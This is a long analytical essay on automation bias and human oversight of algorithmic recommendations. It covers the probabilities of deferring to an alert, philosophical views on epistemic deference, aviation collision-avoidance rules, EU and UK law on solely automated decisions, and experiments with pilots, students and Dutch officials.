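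A patient is also rarely as likely to have the condition as not. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The alert flags 90% of them and 10% of the other patients, while the nurse judges 80% of each group correctly, whether or not the alert flags them. The alert flags 45 patients with sepsis, and she thinks 9 of them don't have it. It also flags 95 patients without sepsis, and she correctly thinks 76 of them don't have it. So when the alert flags a patient and she disagrees, the patient has sepsis in 9 of 85 cases, or about 11%.

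She is right to think the alert is probably wrong, but she can be only 89% sure. If missing sepsis is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary test, she needs to be 95% sure to skip the test. If she draws the blood, she follows a recommendation she doubts without showing automation bias or responding to any pressure. The same reasoning gives much less support to the order Hart refused, because the fluids could have harmed the patient.

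The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic. Blurred scans mislead both people and software, and a system trained on doctors' past diagnoses may repeat their mistakes. The next table keeps the system at 90% and the practitioner at 80%, again with even odds, and varies how often both are wrong about the same case.

| Both wrong | They disagree | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
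|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of cases (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| 6% of cases | 18% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% of cases (she shares all the system's errors) | 10% | 100% | 89% |

The more a practitioner's errors overlap with the algorithm's, the less she should trust her own judgement when they disagree, and the less their agreement should reassure her. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes software in Copenhagen that monitored emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It tended to miss the same patients as the human dispatchers, though it missed fewer of them. When neither flagged an arrest, their agreement was therefore weaker evidence against one than two independent judgements would have been.

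Seeing the system's output first creates another kind of overlap. Suppose the practitioner in the first row reads the output before forming a view and adopts it in half the cases where she would have disagreed. If she does this at random, agreement is right 93% of the time instead of 97%, but a supervisor still sees two matching opinions. Her remaining disagreements are also harder to interpret. They deserve more weight than before if she gave way only where her evidence was weak, but the same weight if she gave way at random. Nobody can tell which happened unless she recorded her own view first.

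### Does an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons?

A doctor who accepts that a system is more reliable than she is can either add its output to her own evidence or set her own evidence aside. Philosophers first debated this choice in relation to human authorities. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces at least some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on. An arbitrator, for example, has already weighed the considerations on each side of a dispute, so a party who weighs them again alongside the ruling counts them twice. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from action to belief, arguing that learning what an authority believes gives us a reason that replaces our other reasons on the question. Philosophers call this replacement of reasons preemption.

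*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out how the view that you should replace your own reasons with a more reliable source's verdict would apply to software. The main argument for this view is that if a system has a track record of reliably outperforming you, mixing your weaker reasons with its verdict can only make you less accurate.

In the example of 90% against 80%, preemption and weighing lead to the same action, because the doctor follows the system either way. They differ over how confident she should be. If she puts her own reasons aside, she stays 90% confident in the system's answer, but if she weighs them she is only 69% confident, and a second scan may then be worth ordering. In the broken-leg case the two views lead to different actions, and under preemption she would follow a system that is wrong about 84% of the time.

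The track-record argument therefore assumes that a practitioner cannot tell her exceptional cases from her ordinary ones. Preemption serves her well when that is true, and a clinician who finds "broken leg" exceptions in too many cases would gain from adopting it. But if she can tell the cases apart, preemption requires her to ignore her best evidence. How well practitioners identify exceptions is an empirical question.

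Another difficulty, which Christoph Jäger raises in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), is that preemption gives especially awkward results when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. A radiologist who has correctly read a fracture on an X-ray would have to replace what she saw with the fact that the software also found one. She would hold the same belief but understand less well why it is true.

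Lange thinks such objections are stronger against AI than against human experts. A user may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything she knows. Human experts hesitate, or give reasons that turn out to be incoherent, and these signs warn us when to stop trusting them, but many systems provide no such signs. Instead, Lange proposes that users should defer by default but withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

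- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The procedure is closer to preemption with exceptions than to the weighing of all the evidence that Lange presents it as, since a user who meets none of the four conditions defers. The last condition handles the broken leg case well, but the procedure offers less to a doctor who is somewhat unsure about everything. The condition about other authorities needs care, because several less reliable people can together outweigh a more reliable system. If two doctors who are each right 80% of the time independently reach the same answer against a system that is right 90% of the time, the system has only a 36% chance of being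 right. Real second opinions are weaker evidence than this, because doctors who trained together and read the same notes are not independent.

Some philosophers doubt that software can be an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems lack abilities that expertise requires, and that we should instead trust a person who has learned to use the system well. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to a similar argument by Boisseau. They argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Whether to follow a recommendation one disagrees with doesn't depend on who is right, because accuracy can justify deferring even to something that understands nothing, such as a thermometer.

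Understanding matters more when a practitioner suspects an exception. She can ask a colleague whether he allowed for the patient's leukaemia, but with an opaque system, as Hildt points out, she can only choose whether to rely on the output. Explanations that a second program generates afterwards may not help much, because they only approximate how the original model works. But she may not need an explanation of the whole model to apply Lange's last condition. From a list of the data the model uses, she could often tell whether it could have taken the leukaemia into account, though not whether it gave the disease the right weight.

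Another objection concerns responsibility. Lange's account leaves the user with final responsibility for noticing when the system is mistaken. A user who cannot see which factors the system used may take the blame for an exception she could not have detected, much like the operators in Elish's crumple zones. A parent who asks why a caseworker wants to remove a child may also feel entitled to more than a score's accuracy rate.

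Grove and Meehl would raise the opposite concern. They imagine a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds, and a physician who replies that statistics are irrelevant because every patient is unique. Nobody should be satisfied with that answer. Similarly, a caseworker who rejects a more accurate method because she wants reasons of her own imposes the extra errors on families. This is a good argument against ignoring the score, but she still has to check whether it misses a fact about this family that would change the prediction.

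### When an organisation can justify compulsory compliance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals between two aircraft to coordinate opposite manoeuvres. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the crew kept following the controller. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

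Pilots at the time had unclear and partly contradictory guidance about whether to follow TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, or the air traffic controller when the two conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, later clarified that pilots must follow the TCAS advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Pilots are justified in following a collision-avoidance advisory they disagree with partly because they have no time to check it. The advisory typically comes less than a minute before the aircraft would be closest, and pilots have to start responding within seconds. At night they can also hardly judge the other plane's path by eye. Engineers, however, can test the system's logic on huge numbers of simulated encounters in which they know what each manoeuvre would do. Following a false alarm usually means little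 more than a short climb or descent.

The case for following a recommendation one disagrees with is much stronger when people must coordinate. The cargo crew followed their TCAS advisory and died because the other crew did not follow theirs. Each crew's manoeuvre is safe only if the other crew makes the opposite one, so a pilot who overrides an advisory endangers people who are relying on her to follow it. That is a reason to comply even if her judgement is as good as the system's.

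A caseworker who disagrees with a family's risk score usually has hours or days to look into it, and nobody else is acting on the assumption that she will follow it. Consistency can still be a reason to follow the score, since an agency may reasonably want its staff to treat similar families alike. But if the score is wrong about some type of family, consistent compliance repeats the error for all of them. The score is also hard to test, because abuse often stays hidden, the agency's own intervention changes what happens next, and a model that works in one county may fail in another.

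Aviation authorities could also name in advance the main reason to disobey, danger to the aircraft, but in casework the facts that justify an override are often ones nobody anticipated.

Sepsis care falls in between. Delay can kill, but a physician usually has time to look at the patient first, as one did when Hart objected. A hospital could therefore more easily defend a rule that every alert requires calling a physician immediately than a rule that every alert requires giving fluids.

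## Legal analysis of when a human has really decided

A hospital that orders staff to act on every alert has already decided what they will do, even though a nurse's name goes on the record. The same can happen without an order if a benefits officer approves whatever the software proposes. Whether the officer has really decided matters legally because European data protection law gives people extra rights when software decides alone, and English administrative law requires officials to personally exercise the powers Parliament gave them.

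### Why advisory systems seem to escape Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, has the person's explicit consent, or is authorised by EU or national law. An organisation relying on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

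In 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect, Edwards and Veale explained that its right concerning decisions based "solely" on automation might help few people, because most software that seriously affects people's lives advises a human. For example, the news organisation ProPublica had recently reported racial bias in the risk scores used in American criminal courts. Such a right would not have covered those scores, because they were at least nominally advisory.

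But a judge who is free to depart from a score may in practice consider nothing else. If automation bias makes human involvement nominal in this way, as Edwards and Veale argue it can, Article 22 excludes some decisions that software has in effect made. Pressure to comply can have the same result, because it can stop a practitioner who sees an error from overriding it. Regulators had not settled how much human involvement was enough to exclude a decision. In April 2017 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was asking the public whether "solely" ruled out any human involvement, or only involvement that influenced the outcome.

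Edwards and Veale also saw a problem with the word "decision". A model usually produces a classification or an estimate, and its developer can say that somebody else decides what to do with it. Even if the output counts as a decision, it may not be a decision about a particular person when the model has only placed her in a group whose members tend to be bad credit risks.

The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities, stated in guidance finalised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. Under the guidance, oversight must be meaningful, not a "token gesture", and the person carrying it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

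This test covers both automation bias and pressure. A caseworker who never opens the file has not considered the relevant data. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who drew blood against her own judgement, had examined her patient. But if she needed a physician's approval to override the alert, she lacked the authority to change the decision. The test is less clear about a nurse who has that authority but expects to be disciplined for using it.

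The Working Party's guidance also gives the example of someone who routinely applies automated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Influence is hard to see in a record. If a careful reviewer agrees with good software in every case for a month, the outcomes are the same as they would have been without her. Her involvement is still meaningful if she would have changed a result she found to be wrong.

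### When the score is itself the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union found a way around part of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but said the details were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But those customers generally could not explain a score they had not calculated.

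The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, and that SCHUFA's software did this automatically. It also reasoned that the score significantly affected the applicant, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If the calculation did not count as a decision, the CJEU said, organisations could get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another formally decide on the loan.

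The judgment largely resolves Edwards and Veale's doubt about whether an estimate can be a decision, at least where somebody relies on it heavily. It also makes it unnecessary to ask whether a loan officer's review was meaningful, because the relevant decision has already happened by the time she sees the file. Her reason for following the score doesn't matter either. She may trust it too much, her employer may insist on it, or she may reasonably think it is the best evidence she has. In all three cases, the applicant has the same need to know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

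The court looked at what happened after a low score, which can be much more informative than an overall override rate. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores and 90 of 900 applicants with good ones. Its staff approve only three people with low scores, even though they depart from the score in 93 of 1,000 cases overall, which looks like a fair amount of discretion.

It is unclear how far the ruling extends to public bodies. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, it said, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the lender generally would not have had the information to give one. This argument is weaker for a welfare office that runs its own risk model, because the office both holds the information and makes the decision. The reasoning about a score's "determining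 role" still seems to fit, but the court did not have to decide that. It also did not say in what share of cases a decision-maker must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

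A much larger penalty against Uber is less informative on this question. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €825 million for driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, there was no human review at all, so the authority did not have to say how much would have been enough. Uber has appealed.

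### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, but the SCHUFA judgment does not bind its courts. Parliament has since replaced Article 22 with provisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". This answers the ICO's 2017 question, because human involvement that is not meaningful no longer takes a decision outside the rules.

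The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to declare that quick approvals count as meaningful involvement, or that they do not.

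The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if nobody had the opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. An officer who approves every recommendation unread has had that opportunity. Since Parliament chose different words for everyone else, there is a good argument that meaningful involvement requires more than the ability to override a recommendation, though no court has yet confirmed this reading.

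If no human was meaningfully involved in a significant decision, the organisation must tell the person affected about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, face further restrictions. Otherwise the new law is more permissive than the old. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

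*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the outcome. An organisation therefore has a reason to describe its staff's involvement as meaningful. Someone who successfully disputes this description gains the right to ask for human intervention. The ICO's draft guidance, in *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes this intervention from human involvement while the decision is being made. The reviewer must be able to change the decision, but if she sees the same score and answers to the same manager as the first official, she may follow the score for the same reasons.

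The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, it would require a reviewer who has real authority, understands the system and can override it, so rubber-stamping would not be enough. This is close to the Working Party's test, but it is still only a regulator's provisional interpretation. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

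Some organisations apparently misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they used automation to recruit staff. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports the ICO's main finding, that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few for a reliable estimate of how common this is, and hiring differs from medicine or child protection. But an organisation's statement that a human decides is not enough to show that one does.

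### Advice and dictation in English administrative law

Under administrative law, when Parliament gives a decision to a particular person or body, they may take advice but may not let someone else dictate the result. This distinction comes from cases that did not involve computers. Jennifer Cobbe (2019) applied it to automated systems in *Administrative law and the machines of government*.

In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had licensed a cinema on condition that it showed only films approved by the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. The court held that the council had unlawfully handed over its power. A few years later, in *Mills v London County Council*, the court upheld a similar condition because the council could still consent to films the board had not approved. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the minister refused permission to dig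 for gravel on farmland under his policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

*Lavender* supports Cobbe's argument more than *Mills* does, because it shows that a person can sign a decision without having made it. In *Mills*, a reserved power to depart from the board's view was enough to make the condition lawful. A public body could argue by analogy that an override button makes its system lawful, but that would not protect an individual decision if the official never considered using the button.

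Cobbe applies the Working Party's data protection test to administrative law, so that a token gesture would not count as a decision there either. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, repeated the test in *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers, and said that using an automated system "could" be lawful where the human decision-maker can show that the review met it. The lecture suggests how a senior judge might approach such a case, though neither it nor Cobbe's article makes law.

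A related rule forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means they must not let a rule or an outside direction settle a case that they should judge on its merits. Cobbe sees a risk of this whenever a system recommends an outcome, because the official may treat the recommendation as the answer. Sales shares the concern and adds that someone may always present facts that the algorithm was not trained to handle.

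In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), however, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that an authority may adopt a general policy as long as it does not refuse to listen to someone with something new to say. A policy of following a family's risk score therefore looks lawful if it makes an exception for a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the score leaves out, but not if caseworkers must follow the score whatever the family says, even if it is more accurate than they are overall. Sales notes that the courts increasingly value consistent policies, so a caseworker who usually agrees with a good system has not necessarily done anything wrong.

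Kazim and Tomlinson identify other grounds on which a court might quash a decision affected by automation bias. An official who looks only at the software's prompt may fail to take account of relevant considerations. If she uses the output for a purpose it was not designed for, she may rely on an irrelevant consideration or make an error of fact. She may also breach the duty of inquiry by not finding out enough about the case.

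| How the official came to follow the recommendation | Part of the token-gesture test in doubt | Most likely grounds for challenge |
|---|---|---|
| She did not read the file | Considering all the relevant data | Relevant considerations, duty of inquiry |
| Her manager forbids overrides | Authority | Dictation, fettering |
| She does not understand what the score measures | Competence | Irrelevant considerations, duty of inquiry |
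| She may override but fears discipline | Perhaps authority | Fettering, if she can prove the pressure |
| She read the file and reasonably trusted the score more | None | Probably none |

The right-hand column shows how existing principles might apply. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. The cases in the last two rows are the hardest for an outsider to tell apart, because both officials read the file and signed.

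The duty of inquiry comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate with selecting pupils, so the secretary doubted that the council could do it in time, but had not found out whether the council could select them without the teachers. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. A decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

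Huq argues that when an authority relies substantially on AI, its inquiries should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. This would help with an official who reads the whole file but gives great weight to a score without knowing how often it is wrong. The tally of hits and misses that Grove and Meehl recommended would be a good start. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, and the legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is demanding enough for AI. An authority could also commission an excellent validation study and still have caseworkers who no longer read the files.

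### Proving that nobody really reviewed the case

A person challenging a decision may find it easier to show that the official missed something than to show why. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that if a refusal letter leaves out an obviously relevant fact, a court can quash the decision without asking whether automation bias was the cause. A challenge is harder when it depends on the bias itself. Their example is a system in which every case flagged as high risk ends in refusal, with cases sorted by risk much as a Home Office tool once graded visa applications.

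Such a pattern is suspicious, but the system may have flagged the right cases. Kazim and Tomlinson warn that the presence of an automated system does not prove automation bias, and the Dutch experiments they cite found people no more willing to follow an algorithm than a human expert. To tell whether officials were relying on the system or agreeing with it because it was right, a court would need to know what they did when its recommendation was wrong. The government may not have collected that information, may have collected it in too little detail, or may have kept it private.

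The official's own evidence may not help much either. Cobbe notes that it is hard to prove a review was real, because an official who glanced at a score and one who studied the file for an hour can both say they considered everything. Software logs showing which documents the official opened, and for how long, would help, but they would not identify an official who read every page and disagreed with the score but did not dare to say so.

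The usual judicial review procedure, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, makes this harder still. As Sales explains, courts normally decide these cases on written evidence, without cross-examining witnesses or ordering the authority to disclose documents. They rely instead on the authority's duty to explain the relevant facts candidly. The claimant must also bring the claim promptly, and within three months at most, which is little time to investigate an opaque system.

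Sales suggests that courts could hear more expert evidence, extend the time limit and apply the duty of candour before a claim begins. Where there are signs of a systemic problem, they could also require the authority to explain how its system works and what results it produces, because the authority has the information. This last change could make the biggest difference, because if an authority has to show that its officials depart from bad recommendations, it has a reason to record when they do.

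Cobbe warns that judges, like officials, are subject to automation bias and may trust a system's output too readily when they review a decision based on it. A court could then conclude that an official was right to follow a recommendation because the recommendation looks authoritative to the court too. Expert evidence about the system's error rate would offer some protection, as long as the judge does not simply defer to the expert.

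### Duties to guard against automation bias

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to prevent these problems before anyone has to go to court. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in welfare, policing and the courts, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it.

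Awareness is a modest goal, because a provider could add a warning about automation bias to the screen without testing whether users catch any more errors. Article 14 also places the duty mainly on the company that builds the system, although caseloads, targets and disciplinary rules depend on the organisation that uses it. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring those organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that punished reasonable overrides would struggle to argue that its nurses had the authority to make them.

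The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for systems used in areas such as welfare and policing, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policies of this kind in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks they can do harm. He objects first that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also objects that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and can blame that human when something goes wrong. The policies would then write into law Elish's moral crumple zone, in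 which an operator takes the blame for a system she barely controls.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it. On this view, an official's authority to override the algorithm is not enough unless someone has checked that such officials use that authority well.

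Defenders of Article 14 can reply that the AI Act does not rely on oversight alone. It also requires providers to manage risks, control the quality of their data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, so the presence of a human does not excuse a bad system. This is a fair answer on the text of the Act, but it is less convincing for the older Article 22 of the GDPR, under which adding a human could take an advisory system outside the rule.

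Another reply is that human involvement does more than catch errors. Sales argues that people benefit from being heard by a fellow human being, and that officials can act as "safety-valves" when a general rule would be unfair to someone. Welfare and housing decisions may need this most. But a claimant gains neither benefit from an official who signs without reading what she wrote, so this argument supports only real involvement.

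John Zerilli and colleagues accept much of Green's first objection but draw a different conclusion. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), they describe how people supervising a reliable system tend to become complacent or too hesitant to challenge it. They argue that, with some exceptions, organisations should not use algorithms for high-stakes decisions unless the algorithms are significantly better than humans at the task. They prefer to delegate to the system the parts of a decision at which it clearly excels and leave people in charge of the rest.

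This would help a caseworker whose software can reliably check a claimant's income but can't judge whether he has a good excuse for missing an appointment. She could leave the income check to the software and spend her time on the excuse. The approach is harder to apply to a single risk score that combines both kinds of question, because she then has to supervise the whole score. Dividing the work this way also openly gives the software part of the decision, so a public body would need to be sure its legal powers allow this. Sales thinks that authority to delegate a decision to another person does not necessarily extend to a machine.

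## Experiments with pilots, students and civil servants

Laws that depend on human oversight assume that a person who sees evidence against an algorithm's recommendation will use it. Psychologists began testing this assumption in flight simulators in the early 1990s by planting errors in the software and watching whether pilots followed them.

### The false fire warning

For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional airline pilots in a simulator with computerised displays. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine based on the message alone, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots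 said that the message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

So the pilots knew the right rule and broke it, although nobody had ordered them to obey the computer. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes how some of them justified the shutdown by recalling other fire indicators, none of which had been present. The message may have led them to see what they expected to see, or they may have filled in the memory later to make sense of what they had done. Pilots who still doubted the fire when they shut down the engine would have had less reason to remember such indicators, so these pilots seem more likely to have believed the message than to have complied reluctantly. Practitioners interviewed about why they followed a recommendation may likewise give honest but wrong answers.

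Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, report that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study tended to show more automation bias. They also cite a 1994 experiment by Riley, in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on an automated system after it had failed.

An older cockpit result is more dramatic, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used a simulated engine problem to compare electronic checklists with paper ones. Aviation Today reports that 75% of crews shut down an engine when their checklist automatically sensed completed steps, compared with 25% using paper. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describe the engine as the wrong one. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) still repeat the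 result in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*.

The percentages probably come from very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what appears to be the same simulation, in which twelve crews tried three checklists: a paper one, an electronic one they ticked off by hand, and one that ticked off items automatically. With four crews per checklist, 75% against 25% means three crews against one. If the type of checklist made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

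Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment on ice forming on aircraft in flight is more informative because it included a baseline without a decision aid. As Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu describe it, one display helped pilots to diagnose the icing and another told them how to respond. Both displays improved performance when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. Sarter and Schroeder suggested that a pilot who receives an instruction tends to skip the diagnosis.

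### Students with an imperfect aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared eighty students who monitored flight instruments, half of them with an automated aid and half without. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The researchers warned the students with the aid that it could be wrong, and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

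In 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six that needed a response and gave a wrong directive for six more. The following percentages come from the averages in Skitka's report to NASA.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 94% | 82% |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 59% | 97% |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 35% | no directive to follow |
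| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Skitka counted any response as noticing the event, even pressing the wrong button, which made both groups look more accurate than they were.

The commission errors are harder to excuse, because students only had to glance at a gauge on the same screen to see that a directive was wrong. They still followed the wrong directives about two times in three. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. However, they also had to attend to the joystick task throughout.

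Over all 100 events in the 1999 study, students with the aid did better than those without it. The paper's abstract states that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it was wrong. If students kept behaving in the same way, an aid would start to reduce overall accuracy once it failed on more than about one event in five. Real users would probably become warier of such an unreliable aid. Some mistakes also matter more than others, and an airline would not accept one missed fire in exchange for catching several more routine radio calls.

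The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so blind faith in it does not explain their errors. The aid was right on 94% of events in each respect that Skitka measured, and the students put the figure at about 82% on average. A better predictor was how far they felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility, which correlated at 0.66 with commission errors. But they answered that question after the session, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

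A second person might not help much if sharing responsibility makes people careless. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for watching the gauges. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students working alone. The student acting as co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, but second reviewers in hospitals and benefits offices usually have other work too. Of the other changes Skitka tried, only teaching students about the two kinds of error made a difference, and it reduced commission errors but not omissions.

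### Answerable for what?

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment on whether people err less when they expect to justify their work. They made some students accountable for accuracy, some for overall performance and some for speed, and left others unaccountable. According to Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, students who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked the aid more often and made fewer errors of both kinds, without taking longer to respond. Accountability for speed brought no such benefit. An agency that judges its caseworkers by how many files they close is also holding them accountable for speed.

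Among professionals the effect was much less clear. In the 1998 simulator study, the researchers told some pilots that they would monitor how the pilots used the automation and interview them about it. They told the others that the data computer had broken down, and turned the camera away. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of group, double-checked the automation more and missed fewer problems. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same pattern for both students and pilots.

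Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu suggest that accountability may work only when people internalize it. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. The 2000 experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided which students were accountable.

A later experiment with 52 students suggests that accountability matters more when a decision aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, participants had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable.

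All these participants had to answer for how well they did the task, so the results are not evidence that a nurse who has to explain only her overrides would check more carefully.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

In a 2012 review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled results from studies of clinical decision support. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. If 30 of 100 clinicians would get a case wrong unaided, about 38 would get it wrong with wrong advice.

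This relative increase is far smaller than in the student experiment, where the miss rate rose from 3% to 41%. The tasks are very different, though. Unaided people rarely miss a gauge in the red zone because anyone who looks at it can see the problem, while doctors working without software get many diagnoses wrong. The pooled figure also averages over different tasks and systems, so a hospital could not expect the same rate from its own system.

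In each of the reviewed studies, a person used decision support on a task where researchers could tell good advice from bad. Many of the studies used simulations or written cases. The researchers mostly examined how the software changed performance, and focused less on whether people would have believed the same advice from a colleague.

### Dutch officials and the algorithm's label

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. The 2,854 participants, all in the Netherlands, had to make decisions about renewing teachers' contracts. They received a prediction about the teachers, which came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Some participants also had other information in the file that gave them reason to doubt the prediction.

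In the first study, with 605 members of the public, and the second, with 904, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human's. In the third, 1,345 civil servants followed algorithmic advice less than human advice. The third study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of an algorithm that discriminated against people with foreign backgrounds.

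These experiments are good evidence against the idea that officials trust a computer more than a colleague. But they provide little evidence about how many errors a bad recommendation causes. Suppose 20% of officials would wrongly let a good teacher go if they had no advice, and 50% would do so after a mistaken prediction, whether it came from a computer or a colleague. An experiment that compared the two sources would find no difference, even though the mistaken prediction added 30 errors per 100 decisions.

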